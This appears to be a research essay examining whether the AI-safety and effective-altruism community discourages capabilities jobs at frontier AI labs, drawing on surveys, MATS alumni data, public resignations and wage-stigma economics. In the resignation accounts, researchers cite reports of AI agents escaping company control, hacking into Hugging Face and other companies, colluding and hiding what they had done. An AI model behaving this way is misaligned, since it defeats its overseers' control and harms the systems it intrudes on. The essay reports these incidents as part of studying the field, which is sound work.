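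Respondents on the permissive side mostly thought that one more employee makes little difference. The adviser who compared a newcomer with the 6,000 authors at NeurIPS was among them, and also pointed out that safety researchers once considered interpretability peripheral but later valued it, so skills that look like capabilities today may turn out to matter for safety. The adviser added that even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

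Another permissive respondent agreed that speeding up AI is bad but thought effective altruists "overfocus" on it, since a stronger safety team or a better-connected employee could easily make up for the harm. A third encouraged people early in their careers to take technical jobs at AI companies, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, but warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity. In this person's experience, people who work on capabilities tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, partly because their colleagues believe it.

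The most unusual answer made the decision depend on trust between companies. Its writer thought the leading companies will have to deal honestly with one another to stop reckless newcomers. The writer therefore considered a capabilities employee at a large company justified if they could, without deception, lower by 1% their company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after reaching transformative AI first. The writer thought 0.1% might be too little and 10% was more than enough. It is hard to see how an employee could tell whether they had met any of these thresholds. The writer advised people who can't judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

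The two respondents in the middle gave the most practical advice. One listed considerations on both sides and concluded that nobody should be confident. This respondent would recommend taking a capabilities job to learn skills only to someone who keeps friends who worry about AI, and taking one to gain influence only if the job is very senior. The other advised specifically against "AGI-bottleneck" work, such as making large models cheaper to train, unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards. This respondent thought students needn't worry, because very few student projects matter much.

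The respondents agree most about publishing advances that bring AGI nearer. The two strictest condemned it, and the one who was relaxed about student projects thought it was "probably net harmful". They disagree more about ordinary jobs, partly because they use "capabilities" to mean different kinds of work.

80,000 Hours does not say where its experts work. Anonymity presumably made them more candid, but it means readers cannot tell whether those who defended capabilities jobs had such jobs themselves or owned shares in a company that offered them.

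Much less is known about the other two surveys. The June 2023 edition of the review drew on one follow-up, and the August 2024 edition drew on two. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the questions or say how many people answered. The first edition mentions that some of the people consulted had strong opinions about which leading company was best, but disagreed substantially with each other. Readers can't tell whether most of those experts supported the stricter rule that 80,000 Hours adopted in 2024.

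### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024 by AE Studio, a for-profit company that also works on alignment, is the largest source that touches on capabilities. AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, nearly all by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. Eligible alignment researchers had current grant funding, and eligible effective altruists spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. By 9 March, AE Studio had enough answers to stop offering donations, according to an update to its *Survey for alignment researchers!*. It lists donations for 93 alignment researchers, so about a quarter of those surveyed either didn't qualify or answered too late for a donation.

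It asked the alignment researchers to rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of these concerned capabilities:

- "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done";
- "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

The researchers generally disagreed with both. More than 60% of them also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. According to AE Studio, this is because they think capabilities research is already moving so fast that alignment research adds little to it.

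These answers don't show that alignment researchers reject the norm. Soares, who exempts alignment researchers, could disagree with the first statement and still ask everybody to leave OpenAI's training teams. The second statement is vaguer, and two respondents complained that the questions in this group were unclear. AE Studio did not ask whether it is acceptable to take a capabilities job.

The sample also leaves out some of the people who take the norm most seriously, because anyone who quit AI research for fear of speeding it up is no longer an alignment researcher. It includes at least one employee each from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and such people have a personal reason to deny that safety and capabilities conflict. AE Studio names these employers but doesn't say how many respondents worked for each.

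One reader abandoned the form halfway, finding it long and poorly worded, and argued that it would attract junior people who were less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding, about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, and the form took around 15 minutes. These figures are good evidence that the respondents were not outsiders, but only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Most had therefore joined after early 2022 and may have little experience of the friendlier attitude to capabilities jobs that Alexander described.

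AE Studio asked effective altruists about priorities rather than jobs, and on average they rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A researcher who works on the EA Survey, a much larger questionnaire for members of the movement, disputed this result. In that survey, global poverty scores only slightly higher than AI risk, other causes score well below both, and the most engaged members favour causes that concern the long-term future. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* covers the same subject for Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey.

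The EA Survey does not appear to have asked whether members should work at AI companies. Its results on how members rank AI risk still help show where to look for the norm, because people who don't rank that risk highly have less reason to object to a friend working at OpenAI. If concern about AI is strongest among the most engaged members, newcomers and long-standing organisers may face quite different expectations.

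### Polls on personal conduct

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), posted on the EA Forum in August 2025, addressed the question much more directly by asking readers to place themselves on an 11-step scale of acceptable personal conduct. The most permissive step was "Ok to be a capabilities employee at a less safe lab", for the sake of the work itself. The next steps were the same job at a safer company, then capabilities jobs taken for career capital or donations, then safety jobs. Stricter steps allowed only investing in AI companies, paying for AI, or using free AI, and the strictest allowed only donating to or working on a pause.

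Of the 27 people who voted, between 67% and 74% accepted working at an AI company in some capacity, depending on how one reads votes that fell between two steps. Roughly a third of all voters accepted capabilities work, another third accepted only safety work, and the rest opposed any job at such a company. About 26% thought it wrong to invest in AI, 15% to pay for it, and 7%, or two people, to use it at all.

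The 27 voters were forum readers who noticed the poll and cared enough to vote. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share accepting capabilities work could have been anywhere from about 15% to 55%. Denkenberger warned that the sample was tiny and possibly very biased. Partway through the poll, Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, reported that he had chosen the most permissive step and was the voter most favourable to acceleration.

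The scale also combined opinions that people don't always hold together. One voter thought it was ok to take a safety job at a safer company but not to invest in AI companies, although investing ranks as more innocent on the scale. Because the question was about what is "ok", someone could also vote for a permissive step and still think the job was a poor choice.

A companion poll about policy drew 39 votes, about 60% of them for never building AGI, pausing now, or pausing after some trigger such as a major disaster. Yet in the poll on personal conduct, about a third of voters considered capabilities jobs acceptable. The two polls may have drawn different voters, but a person can also hold both views, thinking that governments should stop the race and that one engineer's refusal won't stop it. Denkenberger suggested that the wording might also explain the gap, because the policy poll was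 about what would be best and the personal one only about what is allowed.

In 2026, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked 15 researchers, including Alexander, and then EA Forum readers a set of disputed questions about alignment. The topics included benchmarks, animal suffering and digital suffering, but apparently not jobs at AI companies. One reader declined to answer because the terms were so loose that his replies could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Any poll that asks about "capabilities" without specifying the kind of work is open to the same complaint.

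### What members think other members believe

The results so far are all people's own opinions, but Bicchieri's definition also requires beliefs about what others do and expect. Only AE Studio measured anything of this kind. Its respondents gave their own views, then rated the same statements again in the form "I think the community believes X".

The alignment researchers predicted that their colleagues would see capabilities and alignment as incompatible, but most respondents did not. They also wrongly thought that most colleagues expected AGI within five years and that few were hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before it arrived. All three mistakes make the field look more alarmed than its members said they were, perhaps because the most worried people write the most.

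Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a rule but believe that the others accept it. Grace's example of political correctness fits this. AE Studio's result suggests that something similar may be happening with alignment research that has capabilities side effects. A researcher could keep a useful result private because they wrongly expect their colleagues to disapprove.

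The predictions could also have been right about the community and wrong only about the sample. AE Studio compared them with the answers of about 125 volunteers, and stricter people may not have filled in the form. But the same respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues would rank research directions, which suggests that the sample wasn't very different from the field they had in mind.

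A critic ran a smaller poll on Twitter in 2023, asking whether people had known that the 80,000 Hours job board listed some jobs mainly for career capital, and whether that mattered. Of 140 voters, about 70% said they hadn't known, including 55% who also said it was important. The voters were people who happened to see his "EA Twitter" poll, and he told them that there was "no way to tell which is which" before asking whether they cared. The poll didn't mention capabilities. Still, if many users took every listing for a recommendation, they would have seen an engineering job at OpenAI on that board as a sign that the community approved of it.

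None of these surveys measured respondents' beliefs about what other members do, such as how many of their acquaintances had turned down a capabilities job. None included a question about whether respondents would accept such a job if they knew that no friend would mind.

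## Whether the norm changed career choices

The norm changed someone's career if they declined capabilities work, changed role or resigned because others in the community expected them to, and would otherwise have done the work. An engineer who refuses a job at OpenAI because she thinks the work could kill her children is acting on her own view of the risk, and would refuse even if none of her friends cared. Someone who finds the work dull or gets a better offer isn't following the norm either. The community may well have supplied the arguments that frightened the engineer, but that is persuasion, and Bicchieri would call the result a personal moral rule, not a social norm.

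The people the norm influenced most are the hardest to find, because someone who never applies for a job doesn't appear in any company's hiring records and seldom writes a post about it. Counting the community members in capabilities jobs doesn't show how many people the norm deterred. Suppose 200 people in the community could get such jobs and the count is five. Perhaps 100 wanted the jobs and 95 held back because of what their friends would think, or perhaps only five ever wanted one. It is also possible that 40 took the jobs and 35 of them then drifted out of the community because people there disapproved, in which case the norm changed who belonged to the community but not who worked at the companies.

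### Where graduates of the training programmes work

The best numbers come from a 2024 survey by MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. It covered participants in the programme's first four rounds, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 people answered, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (preventing harm from systems that may not be aligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) counted as working on capabilities.

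MATS first published that last figure as 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people it had counted had finished the programme too late to belong in the survey, and two more had answered after the cut-off date. Including those two late answers would make the figure 4.1% (three of 74), but MATS considers that misleading because it would leave out other people who also answered late.

The response rate matters more than the correction, because about 85 eligible people didn't answer, and someone who had gone to train models at OpenAI might well have skipped a questionnaire from a safety programme. If those 85 were ten times as likely as the respondents to work on capabilities, the true share would be about 8%.

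MATS has since grown to 446 past fellows, and its advertisement for summer 2026 said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Another version of the advertisement limits this figure to people who graduated before 2025. The other 20% must include everyone who went into capabilities work, but also people in unrelated academic research, ordinary software jobs or no job at all. A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS warns that the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that the results are best read as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

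One researcher looked more widely, reviewing more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and programmes on AI policy. When a reader asked how many of these people worked at frontier companies, and in which roles, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He extracted the data with AI tools, classified it using his own judgement, and called the results directional. The 4.5% may include people in policy or security jobs, so it doesn't measure how many went into capabilities work. It may also understate how many fellows end up at frontier companies outside safety teams, since some were still in a fellowship.

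These figures don't show how many alumni work on safety teams at frontier companies. MATS said that these alumni generally described their work as alignment, and that some also ticked the capabilities box. The 1.4% is therefore the wrong count for someone who believes that nobody should work at a frontier company, even on safety. MATS promised to publish separately where each person had ended up.

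We can't infer the norm's effect from the low rates, because people who apply to MATS already want to work on safety. The norm became stronger in 2022 and 2023, so a comparison over time might show its effect. Of the respondents from the first four rounds, 78% were doing alignment research, and about 80% of everyone who graduated before 2025 was working in safety or security. These measures differ, but as far as they can be compared, they show no change.

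A better comparison would follow unsuccessful applicants. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers. The people who just missed a place presumably had similar skills and aims to those who just got one, so if many more of them went into capabilities jobs, the programme would have made a difference. This comparison would still mix the effect of the norm with the effects of training, contacts and a stipend. Nobody appears to have published one.

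The programmes may also bring people into AI who would otherwise have stayed away. One MATS respondent wrote that without the programme they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. A reader of the survey of nine fellowships pointed out that, for the field as a whole, the data don't show whether the programmes on balance move people towards or away from the frontier companies.

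Less is known about the companies' own staff. Many of Anthropic's early and senior employees have identified as effective altruists, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many of its employees came from the community or what they work on. Without that information, it is unclear whether the community supplies a large or tiny share of the people who train the models.

### People who joined, and one who declined

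First-person accounts show what people weighed when they chose a job, though the writers may leave out motives that reflect badly on them. One MATS respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join an Anthropic team, run by Evan Hubinger, that studies "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can examine the behaviour. The respondent expected to do useful alignment work that could inform the company's safety policies, and also wanted engineering experience at a frontier company, career capital and savings. The "safety roles only" version of the norm allows this job, but the respondent's reasons for wanting it overlap with the reasons someone might want a capabilities job at the same company.

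Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left one frontier company, Google DeepMind, for another, Anthropic. He explained in *Career Update* that he was leaving partly because of how DeepMind's leaders handled security and privacy research. He planned to work on safety and security at Anthropic for a year, after which he might do independent research, join a university or stay. Carlsmith also moved to Anthropic, for a job that the strictest version of the norm would forbid. Both discussed the particular company much more than any general duty to stay away from all frontier companies.

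Accounts of refusal are much rarer. The clearest is from Josh Engels, a member of Google DeepMind's safety team who turned down both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, he instead joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He said the decision surprised some of his friends and family, because he had enjoyed working at DeepMind and had other offers. Those who were surprised can't have been pressing him to leave, but they may not all have belonged to the safety community, and the article doesn't say what kind of jobs he refused.

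### Robert O'Callahan

The programmer Robert O'Callahan worked on tools for designing AI chips at Google DeepMind. His account is unusually useful because he explained why he was staying and, about ten months later, why he was leaving.

In November 2025, O'Callahan wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that he believed AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed because his work was "quite far removed from AI capability improvements" and would probably add to AI capacity only over a relatively long period. He also thought it was useful to get colleagues to talk about the danger, and suggested that staff could push for regulation or at least weaken Google's resistance to it.

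O'Callahan had just spent three weeks visiting Google offices around the world and asking people about mass unemployment and human extinction. Most of them thought they were moving quickly towards AGI. They generally doubted that it would be good for humanity, but felt that it was inevitable and that Google would probably do it better than someone else. He found them willing to talk, perhaps even relieved, but nobody he met had raised the subject first. Some said they would quit if Google allowed erotic chat in Gemini, its chatbot, and he noticed that they were firmer about this than about the threat to human existence.

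These employees had a sense of what would make them resign, but it didn't include building AGI. They were also a selected group. O'Callahan had heard that, to some extent, the people most strongly and vocally opposed to AI had already left. The norm could have caused those departures, but the critics could equally have left because they were unhappy.

A Google employee resigned on 25 September 2026. He said his team was designing chips that would speed AI up and cut its cost, and he thought progress was already too fast. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports his answers to the usual arguments for staying. He acknowledged that millions of people help to speed AI up, so his withdrawal would have a minimal effect, but he said it would not be zero because some of his skills are uncommon. He had considered trying to influence events from inside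 DeepMind, but he didn't think the effect would be significant, and he could also have influence from outside. Moving to a Google project that didn't accelerate AI was "practically impossible", according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*.

O'Callahan's letter to his colleagues also gave a religious reason. He wrote that a follower of Jesus shouldn't ignore the effects of his work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), which relayed Business Insider. In 2025 he had argued more fully that employees had to weigh how far they were improving the future against their "personal culpability" for accelerating AI. He wrote that God would certainly weigh this, which made "if we don't do it, someone else will" less persuasive for believers. His view is close to a deontological bar, but he took it from Christianity rather than LessWrong.

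From what he wrote, this appears to have been private judgement. He had picked the date some time earlier so that he could leave before a backpacking trip with friends, and he said his departure had "nothing to do with the recent spate of viral resignations". He had encountered the community's arguments, and he left a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, in one of DeepMind's reading areas. But he never suggests that anyone from that community expected him to go, or would have thought less of him for staying.

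It is less clear what changed between the two posts. He already feared disaster in 2025, and in 2026 he still said he worked on chip-design tools and not directly on AI capability. He may have stopped believing that his indirect role excused him.

O'Callahan wants his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human", and plans to study how AI agents debug code and whether debugging tools could help them. A strict follower of the norm might object that this is still capabilities work, though of a different kind and much less of it, because an agent that debugs well is more capable.

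### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This is the kind of work that the norm most clearly condemns. He did it for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and therefore started in about 2023, when Soares and Mowshowitz were publicly asking people not to do such work. If he knew about the norm, it didn't stop him from joining OpenAI or from taking a second capabilities job.

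He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, in a statement reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). His main complaint was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack".

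Coxon also reported that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. So he acted on an estimate of the risk as well as on the companies' conduct. He doesn't mention friends, the safety community or any rule against the job he had been doing.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the moment to call for different conditions. He did not tell them that their jobs were wrong, and a researcher could do what he asked and stay at Anthropic. He was hopeful about an agreement between the American companies to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices,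 such as a temporary ban on improving capabilities. He put more weight on getting everyone to stop together than Soares does, who wants individuals to stop whether or not anybody else does.

### Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and others who left

Bilal Chughtai and Engels both worked on safety at Google DeepMind, so the ordinary version of the norm gave them no reason to leave. Only the version that forbids any job at a frontier company would have, and neither of them cited it.

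Chughtai left in the summer of 2026. He said he was extremely concerned about where the technology was heading by default and feared that humanity was running out of time. He cited the OpenAI agents that had reportedly escaped the company's control and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought researchers still knew very little about how to reliably align AI systems with what people want, and that capabilities were improving faster than alignment. He asked the companies to slow their race, be more open, and coordinate. He said his next job would be helping more people work effectively on catastrophic risk.

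Engels gave similar reasons. He thought there was a real chance, hard to quantify, that AI would cause serious harm within five years. Nobody yet knew how to make models safe enough for recursive self-improvement, and reports of models colluding, hacking into companies and hiding what they had done suggested that current ones weren't aligned enough for it. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate. He also wanted more organisations to hold the companies accountable in different ways.

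Both men explained their decisions mostly as private judgements about where a safety researcher can do the most good, though they also criticised how the whole industry behaves. Their departures left DeepMind with fewer safety researchers and removed no one from capabilities work. According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, this is what happens when worried people stay away. But both men intended to keep working on safety elsewhere.

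Other people left for reasons that had even less to do with the norm. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the company lacked the safety culture of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. He wrote in an essay that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought the criticism was substantial and correct, said Robinson hadn't joined with fixed opinions about existential risk and, as far as Achiam knew, wasn't an effective altruist.

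Alex Turner, another safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind because it had sold AI to the military without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he worked for months to prevent this and was hurt most by watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing. His complaint was about the company's conduct. He thought ethicists had failed to uphold a norm against killer robots, rather than one against making models more powerful.

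Most of these people resigned in public, so their accounts may not show why others left. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic, so the most worried employees feel they have to resign in order to speak. If he is right, the people who explain themselves at length are those who resigned partly in order to speak. Someone who quietly left a training team because a housemate disapproved wouldn't appear among them, since that person would probably have no reason to write about it.

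### What stigma does to pay and hiring

Economists have studied what happens when many people think a kind of work is wrong. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that opera singers earned large sums partly because the public looked down on their profession. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested two predictions based on this idea.

In their model, a worker $i$ accepts a job at wage $w$ if

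$$w - c - \theta_i m \ge u,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the effort, $m$ is how immoral people consider the job, $\theta_i$ is how much the worker minds doing immoral things, and $u$ is the value of the worker's next best option. The lowest wage that the worker will accept is therefore $u + c + \theta_i m$. If people come to see a job as more immoral, everyone who minds asks for more money, fewer people are willing to take it at the old wage, and the wage rises. The jobs then go to the people with the lowest $\theta$.

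Schneider and colleagues first compared wages across Swiss industries between 2010 and 2016 with ratings of how immoral those industries seemed. People rated weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and lending, among others, as immoral. After adjusting for differences such as age, experience, managerial duties and industry size, the researchers found that industries seen as more immoral paid more.

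| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Wage records | Higher pay per standard deviation of immorality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 177 students | 32,638 | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Research assistants | 45 students | 47,935 | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Research assistants | 303 people, broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland | 47,935 | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

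An industry can pay well for reasons unrelated to shame, so the researchers also ran a small labour market in a laboratory. Six people at a time competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a "client" which of ten options to choose. Nine options earned the client a Swiss franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment, while the tenth earned nothing and took a treatment away. In one version, workers had to recommend a good option. In the other, they had to recommend the bad one and state that it would save the most children. Both jobs took the same effort, but wages were persistently higher for the dishonest one. People who had been more willing to lie for money at a charity's expense in an earlier game got more of the work, but only when it was dishonest.

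In the second experiment the number of jobs was fixed, so a worker who refused couldn't reduce the total amount of harmful work. Workers could also give up some money to make their own work less harmful. Anyone who cared only about consequences should therefore have wanted the immoral job as much as a moral one with the same scope for doing good. People who minded acting immorally still avoided the immoral job. Schneider and colleagues conclude that these people didn't want to be involved in immoral work, regardless of the difference they could have made by taking the job.

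The experiment is a small-scale version of the dispute over replaceability and influence, in which 80,000 Hours and its critics argue about whether someone else would take the job and whether a worried employee can reduce the harm. Both were true by design in the experiment, and morally concerned people still stayed away. O'Callahan's remarks about culpability seem to describe the same motive. People who feel this way won't be moved much by arguments about counterfactuals, in either direction.

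The first prediction applies only weakly to the norm, because the last person a company needs to hire sets the wage. For example, ten equally good engineers might all accept $300,000 for an ordinary job. Three belong to the safety community and want an extra $100,000 to work at a frontier company, while the other seven would work there for $300,000. A company with seven vacancies can fill them at $300,000. A company with eight has to offer $400,000, and if it pays everybody the same, the norm has raised its wage bill by a third. Frontier companies recruit mathematicians, physicists and programmers from all over the world, so they are probably much closer to the first case, and the norm probably doesn't cost them much.

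The second prediction doesn't depend on a change in pay. None of the three worried engineers works at the company with seven vacancies, which is the outcome critics of individual withdrawal fear. But one laboratory result makes that outcome look a little less bad. Workers hired for the immoral job reduced its harm more often than workers hired for the moral job increased its benefit, even though the immoral job had attracted people who cared less about acting morally. Schneider and colleagues, who hadn't expected this, suggest either that people who earn more can better afford to be generous or that people try to make up for a wrong. Their evidence for the first explanation is only suggestive.

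Other differences also call for caution in applying these results to AI. The laboratory workers knew exactly what harm they were doing, while many AI researchers think their work is good, so their $m$ in the model is close to zero. The stakes were a few francs. The experimenters did show each worker's photograph and employment record to the others in the market, to imitate how people know where their acquaintances work, but the participants were mostly strangers. The results therefore can't separate conscience from concern for reputation, and the norm is supposed to work through reputation.

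Wider stigma would make both predictions more relevant. Schneider and colleagues cite reports that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and that two tobacco companies considered their recruitment difficulties serious enough to disclose to shareholders and regulators. In the autumn of 2026, Mowshowitz shared a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. People can hold that view without thinking badly of the engineers, but if disapproval spread to them, a company would find fewer people who didn't care about the stigma, as Miller hoped in 2023.

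### Pay, prestige and the safety teams

Pay at the frontier companies is high enough to make friends' disapproval seem minor. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, along with part of his start-up's team, and then lost him to OpenAI. AI companies compete for scarce people whom they expect to be enormously valuable, which would push pay up even if everybody admired the work, so the sum doesn't show that they pay extra to compensate for stigma. But a norm would have to outweigh money on this scale to sway the people at the very top, few of whom have any reason to care what LessWrong users think.

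Fear of AI doesn't usually lead people to leave frontier companies either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Financial Express, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it too. The same report lists seven people who left over concerns about AI. That list is certainly incomplete, and some signatories may have left later, but even if ten times as many people had left, there would be nearly 20 signatories for each of them. Thousands of employees probably share some of the worry behind the norm, and most of them have kept their jobs.

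This counts against a large effect on people who have already joined. It is weaker evidence about people deciding whether to join, who have no shares, colleagues or half-finished projects to give up. The norm ought to affect them most, but nobody has measured its effect on them.

The best explanation for the alumni data seems to be that the community steers people into safety jobs, some of them at companies that also do capabilities work. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 80,000 Hours advertises safety jobs at those companies but not capabilities jobs, and the alumni overwhelmingly describe their work as safety. A technically gifted graduate who arrives through these organisations will hear about many safety jobs and may never seriously consider a capabilities one. The norm could be causing this without anyone feeling pressured, or it could be the result of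 ordinary career advice, which would have the same effect even if no one disapproved of capabilities work.

The norm's effect on career choices matters less if safety and capabilities jobs are similar. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, the field's best-known training programme, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work", because making a system easier to steer also makes it more useful. He doubted that anyone could avoid this without extreme secrecy and enormous resources. He called the companies' current race reckless, but thought that commercial pressure was so strong that somebody would eventually have to build AGI. Kidd therefore doesn't hold the strict version of the norm, and MATS fellows are unlikely to learn it from him.

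Kidd also said that safety researchers might not need to work at a frontier company, because much interpretability work goes well on freely available models, which are about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. Research on supervising systems that are stronger than their supervisors does need models nearer the frontier. Access to the best models is therefore a good reason to join Anthropic only for researchers whose work requires them. For others, the choice comes down to pay, colleagues and influence.
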